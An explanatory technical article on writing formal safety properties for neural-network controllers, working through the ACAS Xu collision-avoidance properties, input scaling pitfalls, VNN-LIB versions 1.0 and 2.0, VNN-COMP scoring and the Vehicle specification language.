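# Specification languages for the safety of learned controllers, and why correct properties are hard to write

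## What has to be written down before a learned controller can be verified?

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that reads the state of a physical system and chooses an action, such as when to brake a car or which way to turn an aircraft. Training adjusts thousands of numerical weights until the outputs look right on examples, and nobody can check the result by reading it. One alternative is formal verification, in which a program called a verifier tries to prove mathematically that the controller obeys a rule in every situation the rule covers. Before the verifier can start, somebody must write the rule in a formal language, with every quantity and boundary fixed.

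A learned controller runs in a loop. In a car that follows another car, for example, a sensor measures the gap and the two speeds, and the network turns those three numbers into a command to brake, coast or accelerate. The command acts on the plant, the physical system under control, which engineers describe with equations of motion. The gap changes and the sensor measures it again, so each output of the network helps determine its next input. A poor decision may do no harm because the next one corrects it, and a series of decisions that each look sensible can still end in a collision.

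### What a verifier does

The simplest rules concern one decision of the network and leave the plant out. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the general problem in one line. Let $f$ be the network, $P$ a condition on its inputs and $Q$ a condition on its outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

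For the car, $P$ might be "the gap is under 10 metres and closing" and $Q$ "the command is to brake". Verifiers usually search for a violation, an input that satisfies $P$ but whose output breaks $Q$. If the verifier finds one, anybody can confirm it by running the network on that input. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule holds.

A computer cannot try every number between 0 and 10, so the verifier has to check whole regions of inputs at once. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for networks built from rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once the verifier fixes which case applies to each unit, the network reduces to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can then handle these equations. But a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ combinations of cases.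 The Reluplex algorithm therefore lets units violate their definition temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when the repairs keep failing.

A few terms recur in all work of this kind, and the following car is enough to illustrate them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | One formal statement that a controller or system must satisfy | "Whenever the gap is under 10 metres and closing, the network commands braking" |
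| Specification | The whole set of properties, with the assumptions under which they should hold | The braking rule, a rule against braking on an empty road, and the assumption that the road is dry |
| Input-output property | A property of a single run of the network: if the inputs lie in one set, the outputs must lie in another | For every gap from 0 to 10 metres and every closing speed from 1 to 30 metres per second, the output is "brake" |
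| Trajectory property (or closed-loop property) | A property of how the controlled system evolves over time | A car that starts 50 metres behind never comes within 2 metres of the car ahead |
| Counterexample | An allowed input, or a whole trajectory, that breaks the property | At a gap of 9.7 metres and a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the network accelerates |
| Sound | Describes a verifier that never declares a false property proved | If it reports the braking rule proved, no gap and speed exist at which the network fails to brake |
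| Complete | Describes a verifier that, given enough time, always returns a definite answer | It ends either with a proof of the braking rule or with a gap and speed that break it, never with "unknown" |

The assumptions in a specification need as much care as the rules. Many specifications state which conditions the system assumes and which it guarantees in return, a pattern described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers and practitioners. A proof that a car keeps its distance on a dry road does not show that it will do so on ice.

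### Why examples and rewards do not do the same job

Developers can already express what they want from a controller in two ways. They can collect examples of good behaviour, or they can write a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of a drive, and train the controller to maximise the total.

A property covers every input in a region, but a data set contains only a finite number of examples. Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate this with robustness, which requires that a small change in the input produce only a small change in the output. Robustness concerns inputs outside the data set, so a network cannot learn it from data alone.

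A reward applies everywhere, but it lets gains in one thing offset losses in another. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for a full trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and deducts 40 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 40 = 10 points, while a car that stays parked earns nothing, so the reward function ranks the crash higher. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found this mistake in published work. They reviewed 19 publications, examined ten closely, and could estimate both scores for nine of the ten. In seven of those nine, crashing scored higher than staying parked.

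A bigger penalty puts the outcomes in the right order, but enough completed trips can still make up for a crash. If the deduction in the example rises to 1,050 points, a crash halfway scores −1,000, and a controller that completes ten trips for every crash breaks even with staying parked. For a 10-kilometre trip, that is one collision every 105 kilometres. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine published reward functions and compared it with accident statistics. They found that even the strictest function allowed a crash rate 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

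These figures are from 2021, and one of the nine functions belonged to a racing game, to which road safety standards do not apply. Lenient penalties can also be justified, because a car penalised heavily for every early crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Better reward functions are therefore possible, but even a good one only ranks behaviours, and training only pushes the network towards the higher-ranked ones. Neither step marks any behaviour as forbidden, and a verifier can prove a controller safe only if someone has specified what is forbidden. That specification can also be wrong, since a property can be as badly chosen as a reward.

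### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Much of the research on verifying neural networks uses the same aircraft system. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, a family of successors to the collision-warning equipment on large airliners. When another aircraft comes near, ACAS Xu advises its own aircraft whether to turn, in which direction and how sharply. The literature calls the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the other one the intruder. Seven inputs describe an encounter:

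| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| $\theta$ | Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| $\psi$ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| $v_{own}$ | Speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| $v_{int}$ | Speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| $\tau$ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | seconds |
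| $a_{prev}$ | Previous advisory | one of five |

The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

Neural networks came into the design to save memory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the original designers modelled an encounter as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty and computed a score for every advisory in every state of a fine grid. The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 left 120 million states with five scores each, which still took more than 2 gigabytes. To fit on older avionics computers, which are expensive to replace because new hardware needs certification, the table had to be under about 120 megabytes.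 A neural network trained to reproduce the table needed only 2.4 megabytes, but it was fifty times slower than a table lookup, a serious problem when the system may have to handle 30 intruders and issue an advisory every second. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the table by the nine values of $\tau$ and the five previous advisories and trained a small network on each of the 45 pieces, so that only one network has to run for any given state. Since $\tau$ and $a_{prev}$ select the network, each network takes only the other five inputs.

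This is close to the best case for learning from examples, since few learned controllers get a recommended answer at each of 120 million points across their input range. Even so, the first large network chose a different advisory from the table at about 2 percent of those points. Some of the differences may well have been improvements, because the network had fewer near mid-air collisions than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But simulations test only some of the continuum of states that a network accepts. Julian and colleagues concluded that simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in all possible states, and they pointed to Reluplex as a way to go beyond simulation.

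In Julian and colleagues' description, the network advises the option with the highest score, whereas in Katz and colleagues' it advises the one with the lowest. The standard ACAS Xu properties depend on the lowest-score convention, so "the score for clear of conflict is not minimal" means that the network does not advise clear of conflict. A reader who assumed that the highest score wins would take the same words as a much weaker requirement, that clear of conflict should not be the worst of the five options.

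### Where its properties came from

The properties began as engineers' expectations in ordinary language, such as that the system should not order unnecessary turns, that regions of similar encounters should get consistent advisories, and that strong turns should not appear when the loss of vertical separation is a long way off. In 2017, Katz and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on compressing the table, turned expectations like these into ten formal properties. Cordeiro and colleagues count nine and credit them to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Property 3, for instance, forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Its formal version gives ranges for the five inputs, including a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet that the English version does not mention. Verifiers now read such properties in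 a common query language, VNN-LIB.

Most of the ten properties held wherever Reluplex reached an answer, but two failed. Property 8 covers encounters with a large vertical separation in which the previous advisory was weak left, and allows only weak left or clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input at which the network advised something else and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Property 2 requires that clear of conflict never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks to which it applied. Katz and colleagues reported that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the fault seems to have been in the property rather than the networks.

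Katz and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete, but those guarantees did not fully carry over to the same experiments. Their program used rounded floating-point arithmetic for speed, which they acknowledged forfeits a strict guarantee of soundness, and it ran out of time on property 7. Timeouts also depend on the tool. CAISAR is a platform that can pass one property to several verifiers. In its tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, the verifier Marabou fails to settle property 1 for one network within ten minutes, while nnenum proves it within the same limit.

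All ten are input-output properties. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, object that proving such properties does not establish that the system prevents collisions. Whether two aircraft collide depends on how the ownship responds to a turn command and on the advisories that follow a second later. When Bak and Tran analysed whole flights, they found collisions. The networks are an early prototype, so neither the proofs nor the collisions transfer directly to a finished product.

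### Three kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that people verify into three groups. Geometric properties refer only to distances between inputs and between outputs, around known data points. Local robustness is the main example. A network $f$ is robust around an input $\hat{x}$ if

$$\forall x:\; \|\hat{x} - x\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta,$$

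where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small constants. Katz and colleagues tested a version of this on one ACAS Xu network, asking whether the advisory stays the same near a given input. At one of their five test points, changes of up to 0.05 in the inputs could alter the advisory and changes of up to 0.025 could not.

Hyperproperties require a guarantee for any input, including inputs far from the data. Global robustness is the robustness condition with $\hat{x}$ also ranging over all inputs. It compares two runs of the network, so it is not an input-output property. To check it, Katz and colleagues had to give the verifier two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and they succeeded only on small networks.

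Domain-specific properties depend on what the numbers mean. The ten ACAS Xu properties belong here, and so would the car's braking rule.

The groups differ in how much human judgement they need. Stating local robustness takes no knowledge of aircraft, except to choose the constants, and a tool can generate such properties for thousands of data points. But because robustness requires so little knowledge of the domain, it is little evidence of safety by itself. A network that advised "strong left" in every encounter would be perfectly robust. Domain-specific properties can rule that network out, but somebody has to think of them first. All three groups constrain only the network. Trajectory properties also need a model of the plant, so they fall outside the scheme, and Cordeiro and colleagues treat systems that include a plant separately.

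Finding the right properties remains an open problem, which Farrell and colleagues list among the challenges for systems that learn. Their two examples are avoiding collisions with pedestrians and politely letting people pass where the local culture expects it. The first sounds much easier to formalise, but someone must still decide what counts as a collision, which pedestrians the rule covers and what the car may assume about their movements. All such decisions raise the questions of what an engineer can express in existing languages and prove with existing verifiers, and how anyone knows that the formula matches what the engineer meant.

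## How is a rule about a single decision written for a verifier?

To check one decision of a network, an engineer has to translate the rule from English into inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs. This usually includes converting physical units, such as feet and radians, into the values the network uses. The inequalities form a query, the low-level constraint problem that the verifier receives. ACAS Xu property 3 is a convenient example because each step of the translation is short. A mistake in almost any step produces a query that still runs and returns an answer.

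### From a sentence to numbers

Under property 3, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest, winning score when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Katz and colleagues translate "directly ahead" as

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \qquad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06$$

and "moving towards the ownship" as

$$\psi \ge 3.10, \qquad v_{own} \ge 980, \qquad v_{int} \ge 960,$$

with distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. An intruder with a heading $\psi$ of $\pi$, about 3.1416, flies in exactly the opposite direction to the ownship.

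These bounds cover far fewer encounters than the sentence does. The two aircraft approach each other at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they pass in less than a second. Slower and more distant head-on encounters fall outside the property. Less obviously, the bound on $\psi$ also leaves out half of the nearly head-on headings. Angles run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so if an intruder deviating slightly to one side of head-on has a heading of 3.12, the same deviation to the other side gives −3.12, which the condition $\psi \ge 3.10$ excludes.

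The property also needs a list of the networks it applies to. Katz and colleagues tested it on 42 of the 45, excluding the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the time until loss of vertical separation was 60, 80 or 100 seconds. This is reasonable because in those cases the aircraft pass each other long before they reach the same altitude. Neither the English sentence nor the inequalities mention the exclusion, so anyone who copies only those will apply the property to too many networks.

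### From feet and radians to network inputs

The designers of the networks normalised the training data: they subtracted a mean from each input and divided by a range. The bounds need the same treatment before they mean anything to the network. DNNV's *Examples*, part of the documentation of a tool that runs several verifiers, gives the constants. For the lower bound on the distance, the calculation is

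$$\frac{1500 - 19791.091}{60261} \approx -0.30353.$$

| Input | Physical bounds | Mean | Range | Scaled bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | 1,500 to 1,800 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.30353 to −0.29855 |
| $\theta$ | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | $2\pi$ | −0.00955 to 0.00955 |
| $\psi$ | 3.10 to $\pi$ | 0 | $2\pi$ | 0.49338 to 0.5 |
| $v_{own}$ | 980 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| $v_{int}$ | 960 to 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

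Katz and colleagues' definition of property 3 gives no upper limits for $\psi$ or the two speeds. DNNV sets them to the maximum values in the networks' input range.

An engineer who forgets to scale the inputs gets no error message. The network accepts any five numbers, and on its scale a distance input of 1,500 means about 90 million feet, or 17,000 miles. The verifier will then prove or refute a property about intruders at that distance.

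Smaller errors are harder to spot. The tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing properties in physical units, normalizes the ownship's speed with a range of 1,200, while DNNV uses 1,100. The bound of 980 feet per second therefore becomes 0.275 instead of 0.3. To a network trained with the range of 1,100, 0.275 means 952.5 feet per second. As a result, the verifier checks speeds from about 952 to 1,154 feet per second, although the specification states 980 to 1,200. The tutorial's example run also uses one of the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out, and it ends in a counterexample, which a newcomer could easily mistake for a fault in the network.

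Property 3 needs no scaling on the output side. It only compares the five scores with each other, and scaling them all by the same mean and range does not change their order. Property 1 caps the score for "clear of conflict" at 1,500, so that cap must be scaled, and it becomes 3.9911 in CAISAR's version.

### From a requirement to a violation

Write $f$ for the network, $y_0$ for the score of "clear of conflict", $y_1$ to $y_4$ for the other four scores, and $B$ for the box of scaled bounds. Property 3 then fits the general form "for all $x$, $P(x)$ implies $Q(f(x))$":

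$$\forall x:\; x \in B \;\Rightarrow\; (y_0 > y_1 \,\lor\, y_0 > y_2 \,\lor\, y_0 > y_3 \,\lor\, y_0 > y_4), \quad \text{where } y = f(x).$$

"Clear of conflict" has to lose to at least one other advisory, hence the "or" ($\lor$). An implication fails only where its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. To describe a violation, the engineer therefore keeps the input condition and negates the output condition, which turns every "or" into an "and" ($\land$):

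$$\exists x:\; x \in B \,\land\, y_0 \le y_1 \,\land\, y_0 \le y_2 \,\land\, y_0 \le y_3 \,\land\, y_0 \le y_4.$$

If no such $x$ exists, the property holds.

Suppose the engineer forgets to negate the required condition before giving it to the verifier. A network that behaves well satisfies the condition throughout the box, so the verifier reports a violation, and somebody will probably investigate. The dangerous case is a bad network that advises "clear of conflict" everywhere in the box, because the query then has no solution and the verifier reports that the property holds.

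Confusing lowest and highest scores has the same effect. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, describes the ACAS Xu output as unusual because the network advises the action with the lowest score, and its example code multiplies the scores by −1 so that standard functions work on them. This is harmless if the properties are changed to match. If someone runs the old query on the converted network, the inequality $y_0 \le y_1$ means that "clear of conflict" is the worse of the two choices, and a network that always advises "clear of conflict" again passes.

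The formula must also specify whether a tie satisfies the property. In the prose of CAISAR's tutorial, property 3 holds if $y_0$ is greater than or equal to at least one other score, which allows a tie for the lowest score, but the tutorial's code counts that tie as a violation. Vehicle's tutorial allows the tie. Exact ties should be rare enough that the difference hardly matters here, but these versions of property 3 are not equivalent.

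A query doesn't mark its constraints as a description of bad behaviour. That reading is a convention, set mainly by the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which research groups have held every year since 2020 to compare their verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) state in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a specification defines a counterexample, and that a property holds if the specification has no solution. *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the competing verifier NNV, uses a file of property 3 in the competition's language but describes the output constraints as defining the safety property. NNV competed under the competition's convention, so it presumably handles the file correctly, but a reader who wrote a new property from the tutorial's description would leave out the negation.

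### The finished query

The competition's verifiers receive the query in VNN-LIB and the network in ONNX, a common file format for trained models. In the notation that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, use for version 1.0 of the language, property 3 looks like this:

```
; Input bounds
(assert (and (<= -0.3035311561 X0) (<= X0 -0.2985528119)))
(assert (and (<= -0.0095492966 X1) (<= X1 0.0095492966)))
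(assert (and (<= 0.4933803236 X2) (<= X2 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= 0.3 X3) (<= X3 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= 0.3 X4) (<= X4 0.5)))

; Violation: "clear of conflict" has the lowest score
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

The operator comes before its operands, so `(<= Y0 Y1)` means $y_0 \le y_1$. Names that begin with X stand for inputs and names that begin with Y for outputs. A solution must satisfy all the assertions at once. Reluplex found no solution on any of the 42 networks, so property 3 holds on all of them, subject to the caveat about rounding in Reluplex's arithmetic.

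The file also does not define which advisory each output number stands for. CAISAR lists the advisories in the order clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right. NNV and Vehicle put both weak turns before both strong ones. The order does not affect property 3, because the query treats the last four scores alike. Property 5 requires "strong right" when an intruder is close and approaching from the left, so a swapped index would test a different advisory.

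Version 1.0 can express somewhat more than a box and a list of comparisons. In the 2025 competition, a specification could join groups of constraints with "or", on inputs as well as outputs. Property 6 requires this for its inputs because it covers intruders at an angle of more than 0.7 radians to the left or to the right. In Property 7, either of the two strong turns would be a violation, so the "or" is on the outputs. According to CAISAR's tutorial, Marabou does not accept such formulas, so CAISAR splits the problem into several queries and combines the answers.

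The language does not allow "for all" or "there exists" inside a formula. The whole query has a single implicit "there exists", which covers the network's inputs. A requirement such as "for every distance there is some speed at which the network advises no turn" therefore cannot be written in the language.

### What version 1.0 leaves undefined

Roy and colleagues list four defects in version 1.0. It has no formal syntax, allows only one network, has no types for numbers, and has no semantics, meaning no exact definition of the mathematical problem a query stands for.

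Because there was no formal syntax, the developers of different verifiers settled on incompatible variants, so a file that works with one tool may fail with another. Specifications were also restricted to one network with a single input and a single output, so researchers had to merge several networks into one ONNX file before verification. A verifier then cannot reuse results from one copy of a network when it analyzes another. The merged file also differs from the one that will run in the aircraft or car.

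The missing types matter because computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, while many verifiers treat the networks as exact functions on the real numbers. Version 1.0 has no way to specify which of the two a query is about, and a proof about one may not hold for the other. Until someone defines what a query means, nobody can prove that a verifier answers it correctly, or that a tool such as CAISAR translates a property into the right query.

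SMT-LIB, the shared language of general-purpose constraint solvers, has long had a formal definition, and its queries contain the entire problem. A VNN-LIB query does not, because the network is in a separate ONNX file. This lets the verifier work on the same file that will be deployed, but it also makes the meaning of every query depend on the meaning of ONNX, which has no formal semantics. A working group began writing a formal semantics for part of ONNX in 2024 and, according to Roy and colleagues, had not announced a release date by 2026.

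### VNN-LIB 2.0

On 14 December 2025 the standard's developers released version 2.0, as Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced. A query now has three parts: a version number, a list of networks and a list of assertions. For an ONNX file whose input and output are each a row of five numbers, property 3 would contain these lines:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X float32 [1,5])
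  (declare-output Y float32 [1,5]))

(assert (<= X[0,0] -0.2985528119))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

Each declaration gives a name, a number type and a shape. `X[0,0]` is the entry in row 0, column 0, which for ACAS Xu is the distance. A network may have several inputs or outputs, for example an image and data about it.

The declaration describes an interface without referring to a particular file. The user links `acas` to an ONNX file when starting the verifier, and the declared inputs correspond to the file's inputs by position. Engineers can therefore export a retrained network with new internal names without changing the query, unless the query refers to a hidden layer, a stage of the calculation inside the network. Version 2.0 lets a query constrain the values in a hidden layer, but the query's author must use the ONNX file's name for them.

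Several networks can appear in one query, and this extends the language beyond single decisions. Suppose the network in the car of the earlier example puts out a braking force, and an engineer wants to show that a smaller gap never leads to weaker braking at the same speeds. A violation consists of two runs of the same network, so the query declares it twice:

```
(declare-network near
  (declare-input A float32 [1,3])
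  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network far
  (equal-to near)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))

(assert (< A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (== A[0,1] C[0,1]))
(assert (== A[0,2] C[0,2]))
(assert (< B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

The assertions describe a smaller gap in the first run and equal speeds in both, but less braking in the first. `equal-to` guarantees that both declarations refer to the same file, so the verifier can apply deductions about one copy to the other. Global robustness has the same form, and Katz and colleagues had to encode its two copies by hand. A related declaration, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights. An engineer could use it to check whether a retrained ACAS Xu network still agrees with its predecessor in some region.

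The types determine which arithmetic the verifier should use. `float32` stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the standard forbids mixing types within a comparison or a sum, even where a conversion would be safe. Many existing verifiers cannot reason about floating-point arithmetic at all, so Roy and colleagues added a type called `real` rather than exclude them. A query that uses `real` must use it throughout. Its author allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on the real numbers and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs. The type records this assumption in the file, where a reader can see it, but does not make those verifiers any sounder.

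Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query without waiting for a formal definition of ONNX. They do this by introducing a network theory, which lists everything VNN-LIB needs from a model format. This includes the available number types and which values belong to each, a way to refer to the values inside a network, how comparison and arithmetic work, and, most importantly, which mathematical function a given model file computes. VNN-LIB takes these items as given, and each version of ONNX can supply its own. When ONNX gains a new number type, only the network theory changes. The `real` type works the same way, with a theory that assigns every model a function on the real numbers.

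Given a network theory, the definition of a query is short. Let $M$ be the model files, $N$ the declarations and $A$ the assertions. For any choice $X$ of input values, running the models gives a value to every declared name; call this assignment $\Delta(N, M, X)$. The query has a solution if

$$\exists X \;\text{ such that every } a \in A \text{ is true under } \Delta(N, M, X).$$

A verifier must either report that no such $X$ exists or produce one. The definition is exact, but it depends on the function that a model file computes, which nobody has yet specified for ONNX. Roy and colleagues have identified this gap, and it is up to the ONNX working group to close it.

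They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language in which a computer checks mathematical definitions and proofs. This exposes incompatible definitions and gives other researchers a basis for machine-checked proofs about verifiers and translation tools.

The type checker in version 2.0 would reject `X[0,5]` in Property 3 because the input has no sixth number. It would accept a distance bound of 1,500 as well as one of −0.3035, since both are valid `float32` values, and it cannot detect a missing negation or a reversed order of scores. A query with one of these errors still has a definite meaning, but not the one its author intended.

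### How the competition settles disagreements

Each VNN-COMP task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Under the 2025 rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a verifier received 10 points for a correct answer ("holds" or "violated") and none if it ran out of time or stopped without an answer. It lost 150 points for an incorrect answer, so guessing raised the expected score only for a tool that was right more than about 94 percent of the time.

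The organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation if and only if the verifier that reported it supplies a valid counterexample. In 2025 some tools supplied counterexamples with missing or incorrect output values, and the rules were ambiguous about this case. The organisers discarded all the reported outputs, ran the networks on the reported inputs with onnxruntime, a standard program for executing ONNX files, and judged the counterexamples by the results.

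This is a sensible test of violations because anyone can repeat it, but it tests proofs only indirectly. If a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, the error is discovered only when a competitor finds a counterexample. If no competitor finds one, the wrong answer earns 10 points. The two verdicts can also depend on different arithmetic, because a counterexample has to work in the program that executes the network, while a verifier may have reached "holds" by reasoning about real numbers.

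### Adoption of version 2.0

The competition's organisers began promoting VNN-LIB 2.0 soon after its release. The VNN-COMP website lists a January 2026 conference tutorial that covered both versions. In February, Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced procedures similar to those of previous years. Before the competition, which took place in Lisbon in July, Roy and colleagues wrote that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to version 2.0 and that the 2026 benchmarks would include some written in it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in the abstract of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, name VNN-LIB as the standard format but don't give a version, so it is unclear from the abstract whether the planned benchmarks were used.

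Switching to the new language takes developers fairly little work. Daggitt's announcement came with ready-made parsers for C++, Python, Julia and Agda, and an offer of help from students. The parsers were 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. VNN-LIB's Python package can also convert a query into the format of earlier competitions, so a verifier can support the new language without changes to its core.

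A verifier can conform to version 2.0 of the language and still accept only the kinds of query that version 1.0 allowed. Version 2.0 includes a standard command that lists what a verifier supports, including limits such as accepting only one network per query. A public solver database from VNN-LIB installs each registered verifier, runs this command and records the output, so that engineers can search for a tool that supports the operations they need.

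## How can a property be stated in physical units instead of network inputs?

The finished query for ACAS Xu property 3 limits the distance to between −0.30353 and −0.29855. An engineer has to undo the scaling to see that this means 1,500 to 1,800 feet, and an expert on air traffic who knows nothing about the network cannot check it. Several research groups have therefore built languages in which the author writes feet or metres and a compiler applies the scaling. The author still has to specify the scaling and can get it wrong.

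### The embedding gap

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between a description in physical units and one in network inputs. They consider a conventional program $s$ that relies on a network $f$ for one step. A function $e$ scales physical quantities into the numbers the network reads, and a function $u$ converts the output back, so the program uses the composition $u \circ f \circ e$. A proof about the whole program then has three parts.

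| What someone has to prove | In symbols | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| The network has the network property $\Xi$, which constrains scaled numbers | $\Xi(f)$ | A neural network verifier |
| Any network with $\Xi$, together with its conversions, has the solution property $\Phi$, which is in physical units | $\forall g:\; \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e)$ | Neither of the other two |
| Any component with $\Phi$ gives the program the property $\Psi$, for example that a car stays on the road | $\forall h:\; \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$ | An interactive theorem prover, in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks each step |

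The middle part is the awkward one because verifiers cannot handle arbitrary calculations in $e$ and $u$, and in a theorem prover somebody would have to write out $\Xi$ by hand. For a network that reads images, $\Xi$ can involve tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) add in *Vehicle* that developers may also want to train the network to follow the same rule. Developers then usually write the rule three times, for the training library, the verifier and the theorem prover, and trust that the versions agree.

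Scaling is only one kind of conversion. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input whose two values, "yes" and "no", are encoded as 0.0 and 1.0. A query can state exactly that the input is 0 or 1, but every "or" gives the verifier more cases, and ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations. Most people write $0 \le x \le 1$ instead, which also admits meaningless values such as 0.005 and 0.97. A proof over the whole interval still covers both real answers, but the verifier may refute the property at 0.97 even if the network behaves correctly on every input that can occur.

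### A car in a cross-wind

Vehicle, the language whose tutorial version of property 3 appeared above, is the most direct attempt to close the gap. Its developers' main example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind whose speed can change by at most 1 per time step. At each step a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, with an error of up to 0.25 metres. The network reads the current and previous measurements and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The program property $\Psi$ is that the car never leaves the road.

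The solution property $\Phi$ concerns one decision. If both measurements lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then

$$|\,c + 2r_{now} - r_{before}\,| < 1.25,$$

where $c$ is the network's output and $r_{now}$ and $r_{before}$ are the measurements in metres. The limit of 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the sensor error. To see where 1.25 comes from, let $p_t$ be the position at step $t$, $w_t$ the wind speed and $\epsilon_t$ the sensor error. The car moves by its own velocity plus the wind, and $c_t$ is the latest change in velocity, so

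$$p_{t+1} - p_t = (p_t - p_{t-1}) + c_t + (w_{t+1} - w_t).$$

Suppose the network output exactly $r_{before} - 2r_{now}$. Each measurement is a position plus an error, so the positions cancel and leave

$$p_{t+1} = (w_{t+1} - w_t) - 2\epsilon_t + \epsilon_{t-1}.$$

This is at most $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75$ metres from the centre. The edge of the road is at 3 metres, so the network may deviate from the ideal output by up to 1.25.

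### The specification in Vehicle

With shorter names than in the published version, the specification reads as follows.

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
type Change   = Tensor Real [1]

now    = 0
before = 1

@network
controller : Readings -> Change

scale : Readings -> Readings
scale r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4) / 8

inRange : Readings -> Bool
inRange r = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25

corrects : Readings -> Bool
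corrects r =
  -1.25 < controller (scale r) ! 0 + 2 * r ! now - r ! before < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall r . inRange r => corrects r
```

A tensor is an array of numbers with a fixed shape, here one or two entries long, and `r ! i` picks out entry `i`. `@network` declares a function by its type alone, and the user names the ONNX file when starting the compiler, so the same specification works for many candidate networks. `@parameter` does the same for a single value, such as a tolerance that differs between cars, and `@dataset` for a collection of examples. `@property` marks the statement to prove.

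In `inRange`, `forall` runs over the two positions in the row, so it only abbreviates a pair of conditions. In `safe`, it runs over all of the infinitely many possible pairs of measurements. The function `scale` is the conversion $e$, which maps −4 to 4 metres onto 0 to 1. The output needs no conversion.

The type checker rejects a reference to an entry that does not exist. It would also reject the listing that Daggitt and colleagues printed in 2025, which declares the name `currentPosition` and later uses `currentSensor`. But the types carry no units. Vehicle's ACAS Xu tutorial labels the distance as metres in a comment, although 1,500 to 1,800 are feet, and the compiler cannot detect the error. The same tutorial defines `UnnormalisedInput` as another name for `Input`, so an author who forgot to apply the scaling function would get no error either. The tutorial's wrong range for the ownship's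 speed, described earlier, also went undetected. Still, such a mistake is now in one visible line of the specification, where a colleague might find it.

### From metres to queries

The compiler first turns the "for all" into a search for a violation. A violation is any set of measurements within range for which the sum $c + 2r_{now} - r_{before}$ is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25.

Next it replaces the use of the network with new variables: $x_0$ and $x_1$ for the inputs and $y$ for the output. The scaling function links them to the measurements:

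$$x_0 = \frac{r_{now} + 4}{8}, \qquad x_1 = \frac{r_{before} + 4}{8}.$$

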